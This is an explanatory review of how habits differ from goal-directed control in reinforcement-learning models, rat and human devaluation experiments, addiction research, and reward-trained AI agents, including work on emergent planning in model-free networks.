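This rule misses devaluation because the learner decides whether to plan from its cached values alone, and spoiling the pellets away from the lever leaves those values unchanged. If the learner planned, it would immediately detect that the pellets had lost their value, but nothing prompts it to plan. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with spoken instructions, which can give the goal-directed system new information without affecting the cached values.

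*Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) reviews a result that neither theory explains. In one task, people planned more on trials where the rewards were five times as large, even though higher stakes don't make either controller, planning or habit, more accurate. In a similar task where planning earned no more than habit, higher stakes made no difference. Kool and colleagues infer that people learn how much reward each controller earns in a particular task and subtract a penalty for the effort of planning. They think this learning may be model-free, partly because carefully calculating whether to plan would use up the effort it was meant to save. If so, a learner could also have an outdated estimate of whether planning is worth the effort, and could keep relying on habit after devaluation had made planning worthwhile.

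### Partly cached predictions

Some learners fall between planning and caching. One kind uses a successor representation, which caches where the learner is likely to go rather than how much reward it will get. For each situation s and each possible later situation s′, it stores M(s, s′), the number of future visits to s′ that it expects under its current policy, with later visits counting for less. It then combines these predictions with the rewards now on offer:

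V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

In the earlier maze, the learner went left and then right for 4 points. If that box drops to 1 point, a successor learner needs to change only R for that box, because M already links a left turn with ending up there. On its next run it goes right, as a planner would, and so passes the devaluation test. Suppose instead that the box reached by going right and then left rises from 2 points to 10. M still reflects the old policy, under which a right turn ends in the 3-point box, so the learner goes left for 4 points and misses the 10. A blocked passage would cause similar errors until the learner had learned new predictions.

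A learner can pass a devaluation test without full planning, but it must register the new reward. With learning switched off, any learner, including a planner, can respond to the change only if its input includes the current rewards.

Another compromise is to plan a few steps ahead and use cached values for everything beyond that. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) studied this strategy, called plan-until-habit, in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*. Such a learner should notice when an outcome within its planning range loses value, but not when a more distant one does. As Kool and colleagues recount, people in a three-step task appeared to plan as far as the second step and rely on cached values for the third. Under time pressure, they relied on cached values throughout.

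Planning can also correct cached values directly. In Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, the learner uses its model of the world to simulate experiences and then learns from them as if they had happened. A rat with this ability could imagine pressing the lever and getting a spoiled pellet, and lower Q without going near the lever. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment in which people first learned to prefer one of two actions and later learned, separately, that the preferred action led to the worse of two situations. Their preference shifted, and more so if they rested briefly before the test. But simulated practice is still learning, so it can't help a learner whose cached values no longer change.

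### Habits without values

A cached value is out of date after devaluation, but it is still a value. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed that habits need no values at all. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, explain that the habit system in this theory strengthens whatever the learner does in a given situation, whether or not a reward follows. A simple version of the rule is

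H ← H + α(c − H)

H is the strength of the habit of taking a particular action in a particular situation, and c is 1 if the learner takes that action and 0 if it takes another. The rule has the same form as the one for Q, but with c in place of the reward.

With α at 0.1, H reaches 0.995 after 50 presses, just as Q did. After devaluation, each unrewarded press lowers Q but moves H slightly closer to 1. The habit weakens only when the learner does something else in the same situation, so a goal-directed system has to override it often enough for a different habit to form.

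Miller and colleagues simulated a learner choosing between two actions. For the first 1,000 trials, action A was rewarded half the time and action B never was. Then the odds switched. The goal-directed system soon favored B, but the habit system kept favoring A until the learner had been choosing B consistently. Control had gradually shifted towards the habit system during the first 1,000 trials, and it moved back towards the goal-directed system after the switch.

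One argument for this theory is that older accounts of habit, including William James's, emphasize repetition more than reward, as does Collingwood's definition. Another is that damage to some brain areas impairs habits and damage to others impairs goal-directed actions, with a fairly clean separation, whereas model-based and model-free values seem to involve largely the same areas, mostly ones that support goal-directed behavior. Miller and colleagues therefore class both kinds of value learning as goal-directed. This classification is a little awkward, because a learner with only cached values would fail the usual test of goal-directed action.

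In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) found a signal in mice that could teach such habits. The mice heard mostly high or mostly low tones and went left or right for a reward depending on which they heard. Dopamine in one part of the striatum responded to reward, as in the standard theory that dopamine carries the prediction error r − Q, but dopamine in the tail of the striatum responded to movement. The movement response shrank as the mice learned which way to go after each sound, and it grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not significantly change it. This pattern resembles c − H, the gap between what the animal did and how strongly the situation predicted it.

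The experimenters then used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as the mice moved to one side after the matching sounds. Over the session, the mice became more inclined to choose that side. Triggering the release when the mice reached the reward port had no such effect. The mice also showed no preference for a place where they received the stimulation, so it probably wasn't acting as a reward.

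Repetition alone could not have taught the mice the task. In a computer model by Greenstreet and colleagues, a value-free controller on its own just repeated its initial random choices. When a reward-based controller supplied good choices to repeat, the value-free controller sped up learning, and it later took over if the reward-based controller's preferences for particular actions faded. The mice showed a similar transfer. Silencing cells in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, but the effect grew once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time. The experiment did not include a devaluation test, so only the models support the claim that these responses would continue after devaluation.

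A value-free habit should be strongest in the setting where the learner practised it. The goal-directed system should have more influence when the cue is unfamiliar, because the learner has no history of repeating the behavior in response to it. If learning is switched off, H stays fixed, and whether the behavior continues depends on how much control the goal-directed system still has. The cached learner in the worked example, by contrast, had no second system to override it.

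### Sequences that run as a unit

*Hierarchical Action Control* points out that the arbitration theories treat planning and habit as competitors. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, give them different roles in a hierarchy. A goal-directed process chooses among single actions and whole sequences of actions, and a habit is a sequence that it has learned to execute as a unit. This saves effort because the planner evaluates only the sequence's outcome, not every step.

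A rat presses a lever, goes to the food tray, eats, and goes back to press again. Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, suggest that with enough practice, going to the tray and pressing again become a single unit, with eating the pellet in the middle. The planner stores a value for the whole unit and doesn't evaluate the steps within it. If the pellet is made unappealing outside the lever task, that value stays the same and the rat keeps choosing the unit.

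The theory gives another reason why rats with two levers often stay goal-directed. If a rat sometimes presses one lever after visiting the tray and sometimes the other, no fixed sequence can form. Turner and Balleine's rats formed habits despite having two levers, but only one lever produced a reward during each signal, so a fixed sequence could still have formed.

Sequences also produce slips, in which the learner carries on after circumstances have changed. Dezfouli and colleagues mention a monkey that had learned to press several buttons for a reward and finished the series even when the reward came early. Similarly, people who mean to take off only their shoes sometimes take off their socks as well. A learner that relies on cached values for single actions shouldn't make such slips, because it checks its situation again before every step.

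Dezfouli and colleagues looked for slips in 15 people, who each played 270 rounds of a game. In each round, a player chose one of two options, which usually led to different slot machines, and then chose one of the machine's two arms. On about 30% of rounds, the first choice led to the other machine instead. The better arm on one machine was generally unrelated to the better arm on the other. Yet when players had just won and repeated their first choice, they tended to choose the same arm again, even if the other machine had appeared. They didn't do this after a different first choice, so they had not simply come to like that arm.

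The theory also predicts that during an extinction test, a rat may stop running a habitual sequence and go back to considering each step. Running the sequence saves time, but saving time matters less when no rewards are coming in. Dezfouli and colleagues trained 20 rats until they had earned about 450 rewards each, then gave half of them an aversion to the sucrose solution they had been earning. Both groups pressed about equally for the first five minutes of the test, but the rats with the aversion pressed less in the last five minutes.

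Fading cached values can't explain that difference, because both groups had the same training and the same lack of reward. The rats with the aversion had apparently begun to use what they knew about the sucrose. Dezfouli and colleagues note that the absence of reward may have acted as a change of context, which also restored goal-directed action in Bouton's experiments. They also leave open whether model-free learning operates alongside sequences.

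If this theory is right, devaluing an outcome in the middle of a sequence may have no effect, while devaluing the outcome the planner predicts at the end should stop the rat from starting. In a new setting, the rat may still start the sequence if the first step is possible, then continue even when the later steps no longer fit. Further learning can break the sequence up. Without it, the planner may keep choosing the same sequence, but it decides again each time the sequence ends. Sequences therefore explain a short run of pointless actions more easily than a long one.

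### Habitual choice of goals

The habits described so far consist of particular actions, but a learner may also be in the habit of pursuing a particular goal. Planning requires something to plan towards, and Kool and colleagues point out that nobody could evaluate every possible goal before choosing one. A cheaper method is to remember which goals have paid off in similar situations. One way to write this is

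G(s, g) ← G(s, g) + α(r − G(s, g))

G(s, g) is the cached value of pursuing goal g in situation s. The learner adopts the goal with the highest G, then uses its model of the world to find actions that will achieve it. The learner does not re-evaluate g while planning, so it can plan well for a goal that is no longer worth having.

Kool and colleagues give the example of a journalist who covers different events each day. Getting interviews was a good goal yesterday and will be again today, so the journalist doesn't need to work that out again. But reaching a president takes different steps from reaching a political dissident, so each interview needs a new plan.

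*Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (Cushman and Morris, 2015) tested this idea with a game, which Kool and colleagues describe in detail. On each turn, players chose between two actions from a set of four. Actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue state, and actions 2 and 4 usually led to a red one. Occasionally an action led to a green state instead, and all four were equally likely to do so. Choosing action 1 therefore showed that the player was aiming for blue.

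The important turns were those on which a player chose action 1, landed in green by chance, and won or lost there. The result should not affect a pure planner's later choices among the four actions, because green is equally likely whatever the player does and the result carries no information about blue. A learner with cached values for single actions might choose action 1 more often after a win, but would have no reason to favor action 3. In several experiments, a win in green did make players more likely to choose action 3. They seem to have credited the win to the goal of reaching blue, then chosen another action that served that goal.

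Habitual goal selection matters most for a capable agent, because it allows the agent to intelligently pursue something it no longer values. A rat that habitually presses one lever is stuck if the lever jams. A journalist who has decided that the news is worthless might still arrive at work and try to interview a minister, because that is what a working day has always involved. If the minister's press office refused, the journalist might try a former adviser, offer to submit questions in writing, or wait outside a committee room. An observer would conclude that the journalist badly wanted the interview.

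Overcoming obstacles like these shows that the journalist knows what each action leads to, but not that the journalist wants the result. Dolan and Dayan require both for goal-directed action, although people often take overcoming obstacles as a sign of it. A test that only blocks the usual route would therefore miss the habit.

A change of setting may not end the pursuit either. The cue for a habitual goal can be very general, such as the start of a working day or a new project, and planning can adapt the means to the new setting. G would never fall if learning were switched off. Further learning would lower it, but each correction might take a whole attempt at the goal. In the worked example, the cached learner stopped pressing after 16 unrewarded presses, which might take a rat a minute, but 16 unrewarded projects could take an agent years.

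This assumes that the agent doesn't check the goal before acting on it. Kool and colleagues also suggest that cached values might play a smaller role, only narrowing the options to a few that the planner then evaluates. Such an agent would discover that a goal had become worthless as soon as it considered it. The experiment by Cushman and Morris can't settle which arrangement is more common, because it measured how a reward affected later choices and did not devalue a goal. A more direct test would train people to pursue a goal, make it worthless, and then offer them a route to it that they had never used.

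## Whether people form such habits, and what else can look like one

Extra practice has rarely made people insensitive to devaluation in the laboratory. One experiment found the effect in 2009, but several larger attempts to repeat it failed. Many participants in these experiments keep pressing a key for a snack just after eating their fill of it, but some probably still want the snack, and others may have a different reason to press. Habits show up more reliably when people have to respond within about half a second, before they have had time to think.

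### Attempts to produce habits through long training

Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009) adapted the rat procedure for people lying in a brain scanner. An abstract picture appeared on a screen with a sign showing which key to press, and participants could press it as often as they liked. One picture and key earned a sweet snack, and another pair earned a savory one. The snacks came on an interval schedule averaging ten seconds. After either one or three days of training, participants ate one of the snacks until they no longer found it appealing, then returned to the keys for an extinction test. Those with one day of training pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, while those with three days kept pressing for it.

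This looked like the human counterpart of the overtraining effect in rats, but the two groups had only 16 and 15 people. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, warn that small samples can make an effect look larger than it is. They also report five failed attempts between 2011 and 2016 to create habits through long training.

In one attempt, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks. A square on the left of the screen meant a shock to the left wrist was coming unless they pressed the left pedal, and the right side worked the same way. Some students practised with each signal twice and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that this wrist would get no more shocks. The extra practice did not make students more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist.

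A second version used a loud noise instead of shocks. A third used a computer task in which people pressed the correct key for each picture to earn rewards, until some of the rewards lost their value. The last two attempts repeated Tricomi's snack task. Longer training did not increase habitual responding in any of the five. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* describes another experiment in which longer training had no such effect. Some people had five times as much avoidance training as others, although all in a single session.

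Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*, then ran the snack task with five separate samples, totaling 306 people, in Pasadena, Hamburg, Sydney and Tel Aviv. They had registered their main analysis in advance. In all five samples, participants cut back more on the snack they had just eaten than on the other one, and the length of training made no reliable difference in any of them. When these results were combined with the earlier ones, for a total of 402 people, the groups with longer training adapted slightly less, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

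Pool and colleagues wondered whether anxiety could explain the conflict with Tricomi's 2009 result. Among the 199 participants who completed questionnaires, those with little anxiety and worry became less sensitive to devaluation after longer training, while those with high levels were already insensitive after one day. Anxious people seem less likely to volunteer for scanner studies, so Tricomi's participants may have been unusually calm.

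In *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain at the individual and group levels*, Gera, Bar Or and colleagues (2023) went back to the scanner to test this in 123 people. Two of the original authors were on the team. They again found no effect of training length, and only a weak trend with anxiety. They think the simplest conclusion is that the 2009 result was a false positive or that some unknown factor explains the difference.

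The snack task has features that could favor either habit or goal-directed behavior. It has two actions and two foods, a combination that usually keeps rats goal-directed, but it also has an interval schedule and a distinct picture for each key. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2022), in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, suggest that rats with two levers often stay goal-directed because no separate signal accompanies each lever, which leaves little to trigger a habit. Human tasks nearly always provide such signals.

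### Fast habits or incomplete devaluation

People in the snack experiments differed widely, which the averages don't show. Pool and colleagues calculated how much further each participant's pressing fell for the devalued snack than for the other one. The scores formed two clusters. One contained 94 people who had clearly cut back on pressing for the devalued snack, and the other contained 212 who had changed little or not at all. The second cluster included about two-thirds of the participants trained for one day (101 of 149) and slightly more of those trained for three days (111 of 157). Gera and colleagues also found that most of their participants barely adjusted.

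Both teams suggest that the task creates habits within a day. If most participants had already formed habits after the first day, two more days of training could add very little. The idea is plausible, because interval schedules produce habits quickly in rodents, and it would explain all the failed replications. But it is hard to test with this task alone, because if it is true, we would expect to see no training effect.

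Both teams also raised a simpler possibility. Participants knew they didn't have to eat the snacks they won, and pressing a key took almost no effort. Gera and colleagues add that the only alternative was to sit and stare at a motionless picture.

In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of the apparently habitual participants still wanted the snack, so they replaced the snacks with money. Students at the University of Málaga pressed keys to earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which added to a payment of up to €15. As before, rewards became available every ten seconds on average. One group completed two blocks of training in a day, and the other twelve blocks over three days.

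After training, the students were tested on which picture went with which reward. Sixteen of the 123 failed and were excluded, leaving 107. These students then read a message that turned one reward into a loss: "From now on, acquiring GOLD will REDUCE your MONEY". They rated how pleasant they found each reward and went straight into an extinction test. Unlike a full stomach, this kind of devaluation gives people a positive reason to stop, and it doesn't change the value of the other reward.

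Pressing for the devalued reward fell sharply in both groups, and the length of training did not reliably change how much it fell. The scores again formed two clusters, although Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had predicted a single goal-directed one. This time 71 people were in the sensitive cluster and 36 in the other. Even those 36 mostly cut back, adapting on average about as much as the "sensitive" participants in the earlier snack experiments.

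Habit-like participants were also less common among students who had practiced more. They made up 24 of the 55 students with one day of training and 12 of the 52 with three days. If habits had formed on the first day and then strengthened, the three-day group should not have had a smaller share. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think the students with more practice understood the task better, so the change in instructions confused fewer of them.

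Students who kept pressing for the devalued reward tended to rate it as less unpleasant than the others did, which suggests that some of them had missed or misunderstood the message. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues then reanalyzed the data from the two snack experiments. In both, people whose liking for the devalued snack had dropped less, relative to the other snack, also adjusted their pressing less. How much their hunger had dropped made no difference.

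These results favor incomplete devaluation over habits that form in a day, but they don't settle the matter. The rank correlations between devaluation and behavior were between 0.20 and 0.32 in the three datasets, so most of the variation in persistence had some other source, although a single rating is a crude measure of how much someone wants a snack. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also changed both the reward and the way they devalued it, and an explicit warning about money may prompt people to think in a way that a full stomach doesn't. Randomly assigning people to one method or the other would be a better test, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment had no such comparison group.

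They also argue from theory that one day of training should leave a weaker habit than three days, so a good test should detect the difference. This argument is less convincing than their data, since the amount of practice predicts habit poorly even in rats.

Other researchers still treat people who persist in such tests as fast habit-formers. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* reports that activity in the posterior putamen during early training predicted which of 199 people would later respond habitually after devaluation. Researchers regard this area as the human counterpart of the dorsolateral striatum, which rats need for habits. The finding is some independent support for the idea that habits can form quickly. But the study classified people as habitual by a devaluation test, so anyone who simply still wanted the reward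 would have been mislabeled.

### Habits under time pressure

People may also form habits that a slow, self-paced test can't detect. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) taught participants to press a different key for each of four symbols. Some practised only until they had learned the keys, and others practised for 4,000 trials over four days. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols and controlled how long people had to prepare each response. People who had trained for four days tended to press the old key when they had 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, but pressed the new one when they had more time. People with little training did not show the same tendency to press the old key.

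Practice had evidently made the old response come to mind first, and people needed only a fraction of a second more to replace it. This is good evidence for a link between a situation and a response, but it isn't a devaluation test, in which the response's result stops mattering to people. Here, participants still wanted to be correct, and the old response persisted even though a different key was now correct.

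An experiment by Luque and colleagues (2020) came closer to devaluation. Participants pressed keys to earn diamonds whose values could change, so the best key to press sometimes changed too. They did choose according to the new values, but under time pressure habit slowed them down when the right key differed from the one they had practised, and the delay grew with training.

*Computational insights from a novel habit induction protocol* (Oh and Collins, 2025) found habitual slips without forcing people to answer fast. Participants practised guiding an orange figure through a maze with one set of keys for 200 or 600 trials. They then learned a second set for a blue figure, with the keys for two of the maze's arms reversed. In the test, orange and blue trials were mixed unpredictably. The figure's color appeared only at the start of each trial, so people had to remember it until they reached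 the end of the maze. There they had three seconds to press keys freely.

Between half a second and one second into that period, the group with 600 trials favoured the orange keys more than the group with 200. By the last half-second, the two groups no longer differed reliably. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports the same early bias in two experiments, and there too it had largely disappeared by the end.

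Oh and Collins excluded about half of their participants, mostly for inattention or for responding in ways that made the test uninterpretable. They excluded people who failed to learn the blue keys, so they may have removed some of those with the strongest habits. Their computer model also reproduced the general pattern without a separate habit system. It mixed the values learned for the two colors, and the wrong color's values had more influence early in the response than later. Such slips can therefore come from using the wrong set of learned values as well as from a response that ignores value.

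Habits formed outside the laboratory show up in a similar way. Watson and colleagues describe an experiment by Ceceli and colleagues (2020) in which people had to respond to some colors and hold back for others. Participants found it harder to hold back when the stop signal was green than when it was red, purple or blue, presumably because years of traffic lights had taught them to go on green.

These experiments help explain why the snack task might miss habits. Each picture stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds, long enough to notice and suppress an unwanted response. The task also requires people only to refrain from pressing, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite Du and Haith (2025), which found that practice affects the choice of a response more than the decision to start one. Another standard test, in which reward stops depending on the response, also seems to miss habits. *The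 degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* found no sign of habit with this test after three days of training, and attributed that to the test's lack of sensitivity.

Everyday habits may also take longer to form than most experiments allow. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* presents a task meant to overcome the earlier failures. It notes that people form real habits over weeks or months in familiar surroundings, whereas laboratory experiments fit the training into a few sessions and more or less require participants to respond.

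The null results from slow tests therefore don't show that people lack habits. But the forced-response results give little reason to expect a healthy adult to work for hours, out of habit alone, towards something they know is worthless. People make the old response if they must act at once, but with another second they can usually do something else. The old response could still return each time the cue does, especially if they are tired or distracted.

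### Persistence without a habit

Incomplete devaluation may also have misled researchers outside the snack task. Schwabe and Wolf (2009) reported that people under stress kept choosing a food they were full of, which suggested that stress makes behavior habitual. Buabang and colleagues (2023) repeated the study but made the food taste bad instead of filling people up. Both stressed and unstressed participants then rejected it. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues explain that stress may have seemed to produce habits in the earlier study only because fullness did not devalue the food enough.

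Fullness can also cause the opposite problem by making the comparison food less appealing. In Pool's data, people who seemed insensitive to devaluation rated the snack they had not eaten somewhat lower than other participants did, although the difference was not significant under a stricter statistical test. Someone who has lost interest in both snacks will press about equally for each, and so will count as habitual on the usual score.

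An action can also serve a goal that the experimenter hasn't devalued. Neal and colleagues (2011) found that people who regularly ate popcorn at the cinema were more likely to eat stale popcorn there. Many psychologists regard this finding as a classic demonstration of habit, but Jan De Houwer has suggested that these people may think a film isn't complete without popcorn, even bad popcorn. A participant in the snack task might likewise press to pass the time, to save a snack for later, or because a high total seems like good performance.

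There is less evidence that such actions serve another goal than that devaluation was incomplete. De Houwer reinterpreted the popcorn result this way without testing for the other goal, and people can imagine a goal behind almost any action. Watson and colleagues object that some actions are plainly unwanted, such as driving to work on a Saturday when you meant to visit a friend. To test the explanation, an experimenter has to name the other goal and remove it. For example, if people eat stale popcorn to complete an evening at the cinema, they should stop eating it when the film is cancelled.

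A learner may also plan well but fail to realize that the change applies to its current situation. In *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023) simulated a rat that chose every action by planning and had no cached values or habits. It assumed that different rules might apply in different contexts, and it had to infer its context from clues such as the room and the presence of a lever.

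In one set of simulations, the simulated rat had 30 training trials in which pellets were pleasant, followed by 15 in which eating them led to illness. It mostly treated the illness as new information about the same context, so it changed its mind about pellets and pressed less. In another set, it had 60 pleasant trials first. The illness then contradicted so much experience that a second context explained it better. The rat learned that pellets were harmful in the new context and left its beliefs about the old one unchanged. When the lever returned, it inferred that it was back in the old context, predicted a good pellet, and pressed.

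This learner passes a check that researchers often rely on. It refused pellets when it got them without the lever, because this situation was more like the illness trials than the training. An experimenter would conclude that the devaluation had worked and that the pressing must be a habit. Real rats have shown a similar combination. In an experiment by Bouton and colleagues, rats that had become ill in a different room pressed as much as rats without the aversion, yet ate fewer pellets when they got them in the training room.

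The simulation shows that planning can produce the overtraining effect, but not that it does so in real animals. Garrett and colleagues concede that their model has trouble explaining devaluation by fullness, since a full animal is still full when it returns to the lever. The model also can't easily explain why an animal would keep pressing after reward stops depending on the press. It therefore suits experiments with illness better than the snack task. Garrett and colleagues think real brains probably use simpler shortcuts as well.

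Clear evidence that the old context has changed should stop this planner at once, without practice at a different response. A person with a strong habit could accept the same evidence and still slip back into the old behavior.

### The dispute over addiction

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether addiction is a habit. On the habit view, repeated drug use gradually shifts control from the dorsomedial to the dorsolateral striatum, and cues then trigger drug use whatever its consequences. *Bad habits–good goals?* describes this shift in control as central to theories of habit. Some animal studies fit the habit view, because responding for drugs often becomes insensitive to devaluation more readily than responding for natural rewards. But the rats that worked for alcohol stayed goal-directed despite long training.

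People with addictions also do worse than others in some devaluation tests. De Wit and colleagues doubt that this shows unusually strong habits in people with compulsive disorders, since performance on the tests doesn't change with the amount of training. They think a better explanation is weak goal-directed control, which would leave ordinary habits less restrained.

Getting drugs often requires new plans, which a fixed response to a cue can't supply. Hogarth and Chase (2011) tried to devalue tobacco by letting smokers smoke their fill, but cues linked to tobacco still made them work for cigarettes. The smokers knew they would want a cigarette again later, so this need not have been habit. Garrett and colleagues add that people may not apply what they learn about a drug's harms in one setting when they are in another, which could help explain why old surroundings can bring on a relapse.

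The habit view seems more convincing for lighting a cigarette than for crossing town to buy a packet. Flexible drug-seeking could still reflect a habitual choice of goal, but most devaluation tests involve pressing a familiar key, so they would not reveal this.

### Checks before calling persistence a habit

A few precautions make a devaluation test much stronger evidence of habit:

- Measure the loss of value separately for each participant. A large average drop in liking can hide a minority, or even a majority, who still want the reward.
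- Check that participants know which action earns which reward, and that they have understood the change.
- Make clear that the change applies in the test. People can be told this directly, while an animal may need to experience the devalued outcome in the training box. A refusal to eat it without the lever present is not enough.
- Attach a cost to each response, and give participants something else worth doing. Otherwise boredom or a small remaining interest in the reward is enough to keep them pressing.
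- Look at the actual number of responses. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found people in the "insensitive" cluster who had never once pressed for the devalued reward during the test. They had pressed so little in training that their scores could hardly fall.
- Test enough participants, and decide in advance which part of the test to analyze. Watson and colleagues point out that a small study can easily miss a real effect of devaluation, and that the effect may shrink as everyone stops responding.
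- Vary the amount of practice, and look for a positive sign of habit. The most convincing human results show a practised response that a familiar cue sets off quickly, that becomes more intrusive with training, and that people can suppress when they have more time.

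## What reward training leaves in a reinforcement-learning agent

Artificial agents are easier to test for habits than people are, because an experimenter can set a reward to any number, switch off learning, and inspect the network that chooses the actions. Reward training does not necessarily produce habits, even though it strengthens whatever the agent did before the reward arrived. Some agents trained this way plan, and some adjust at once when rewards change. Others keep heading for a target that has lost most of its value, though habit is not always the reason.

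### The case for calling a trained policy a habit

Policy-gradient methods, a common family of reward-training algorithms, adjust the policy directly. After the agent acts, the algorithm changes the network's weights:

θ ← θ + α(R − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. R is the reward that followed, b is a baseline, usually an estimate of the reward the agent normally gets, and α sets the size of the step. The action becomes more likely in that situation if the reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

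The reward affects only the size and sign of the change. The rule does not include what the reward was or why it was worth having. When training stops, R and b are no longer used, and only π(a | s), a mapping from situations to actions, remains. This mapping is close to the situation-response link that psychologists use to explain habit.

Suppose an agent can press a lever or rest, and a single weight θ sets its probability of pressing, p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). After a press, ∇ log π is 1 − p. If p is 0.5 and the learning rate α is 0.1, a press that earns 1 more than the baseline raises θ by 0.05, and p rises to about 0.51. Spoiling the pellets away from the lever doesn't change θ, so the agent keeps pressing as often as before, no matter how much it has practised.

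Practice slows this agent's unlearning. A press that earns 1 less than the baseline lowers θ by 0.05 when p is 0.5, but by only 0.001 when p is 0.99, so the well-practised agent's weight changes fifty times more slowly at first. Practice made much less difference to the learner with cached values.

The network can represent reward, although the update rule doesn't require it to. Many algorithms train a second output, called a critic, to predict future reward, and use its prediction as the baseline. If the critic shares layers with the policy, those layers carry information about expected reward, and the policy could come to use it.

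The best-known statement of the argument in AI safety is Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which deals mainly with policy-gradient methods. In its example, a person presses a button to reward an AI each time it puts trash in a can. The resulting updates strengthen the computations that led the AI to put the trash there, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. They don't especially tend to make the AI want the button pressed, unless thoughts about the button were already helping to produce the rewarded actions.

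If this is right, removing the reward may make no difference to a trained agent because reward was never the outcome it was working for. But the agent could still have a goal. Alex Turner expects capable agents to intelligently pursue things that accompanied reward in training, such as getting trash into cans. Such an agent could still be sensitive to devaluation if the experimenter devalued what it was pursuing. The essay is therefore better evidence against equating reward with the agent's goal than for treating the whole policy as a habit.

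Alex Turner has since added the qualification that language models learn about reward from text before reward training begins, so the training could strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### Planning in networks trained without a model

The update rule also does not determine how the network chooses an action. An action depends on the computations that precede it, and the update can adjust all the weights involved. If the network predicted the results of several moves before choosing one, a high reward strengthens the computation behind those predictions as well as the tendency to choose that move. A model-free training method can therefore produce a network that plans.

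Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, used this possibility to explain how the brain might learn to plan. They used a model-free method to train a recurrent network, in which activity carries over from one step to the next. The network's input included its last action and the reward that followed. They then froze the weights and tested the network on a task that neuroscientists use to tell planning from model-free learning.

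In this task, the agent chooses between two actions. One leads to a red place 80% of the time and to a blue place otherwise, and the other does the reverse. Each place gives a reward with a certain probability, which changes from time to time. Suppose the agent takes the action that usually leads to red, but lands in blue and is rewarded. A model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat that action, because a reward followed it. A planner switches to the other action, because it is more likely to lead to blue.

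The network tended to switch, as rats and people usually do. Since its weights could not change, it must have adapted through its activity, which carried information about recent choices and rewards. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), an earlier paper by Wang and others, reported a similar result. In that paper, performance fell to chance when the network's input left out the rewards.

An agent could switch in this way without planning. Its network could learn to recognize from recent wins that blue is currently the better place, and learn separately which action earns the most reward when it is. It would then have a trained response to each phase of the task and would never need to work out where an action leads. *Learning to reinforcement learn* suggests that its own network worked this way, and the 2018 experiments on the same task could not rule it out either.

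Wang's team therefore devised a harder test, with 32 places connected by a fixed set of routes. In every episode they shuffled the rewards, so that one place was worth 5 points, ten were worth 1, and the other 21 were worth -1. The network received the new list of rewards as input, had five steps to compute before moving, and then made five moves. The rewards could be arranged in more than a billion ways, far too many for the network to learn a separate response to each.

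The network came close to the best possible score on arrangements it had not been trained on. It did better than both an agent that took the shortest route to the largest reward and a learner that used a successor representation. Its estimate of future reward also became more accurate during the five steps before it moved, which suggests that it was using the time to compare routes.

The network had, in effect, passed a devaluation test many times. A place worth 5 points in one episode could be worth -1 in the next, and the network adjusted without further training. But it had trained on changing rewards from the start, so reading the list earned it more points. If the rewards had never changed, a network that ignored the list would have scored just as well, so training would not have favored one that used it.

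*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a later extension in which a similar network also learns from imagined experience. This resembles Dyna, in which a learner practises inside its own model of the world, but here the imagined experience changes the network's activity rather than its weights. Such an agent could still change its choice after imagining a bad outcome, even if its weights were frozen.

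These experiments test for planning by observing behavior. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The network has no explicit model of the game, but it runs three rounds of internal computation before every move.

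Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. To look for these sequences, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from which side.

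A probe with only 160 adjustable numbers predicted these future events from the activity at a single position in the network. It did much better than a similar probe given only the puzzle, so the network had apparently computed much of the answer already. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the grid, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

The paths also changed as the network computed. In one example, the arrows first followed a short route that would not work, then shifted to a longer one that did. Some paths grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once. When Bush and colleagues altered the internal plans, the agent's behavior changed to match. This is better evidence than the probes alone, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect what it does.

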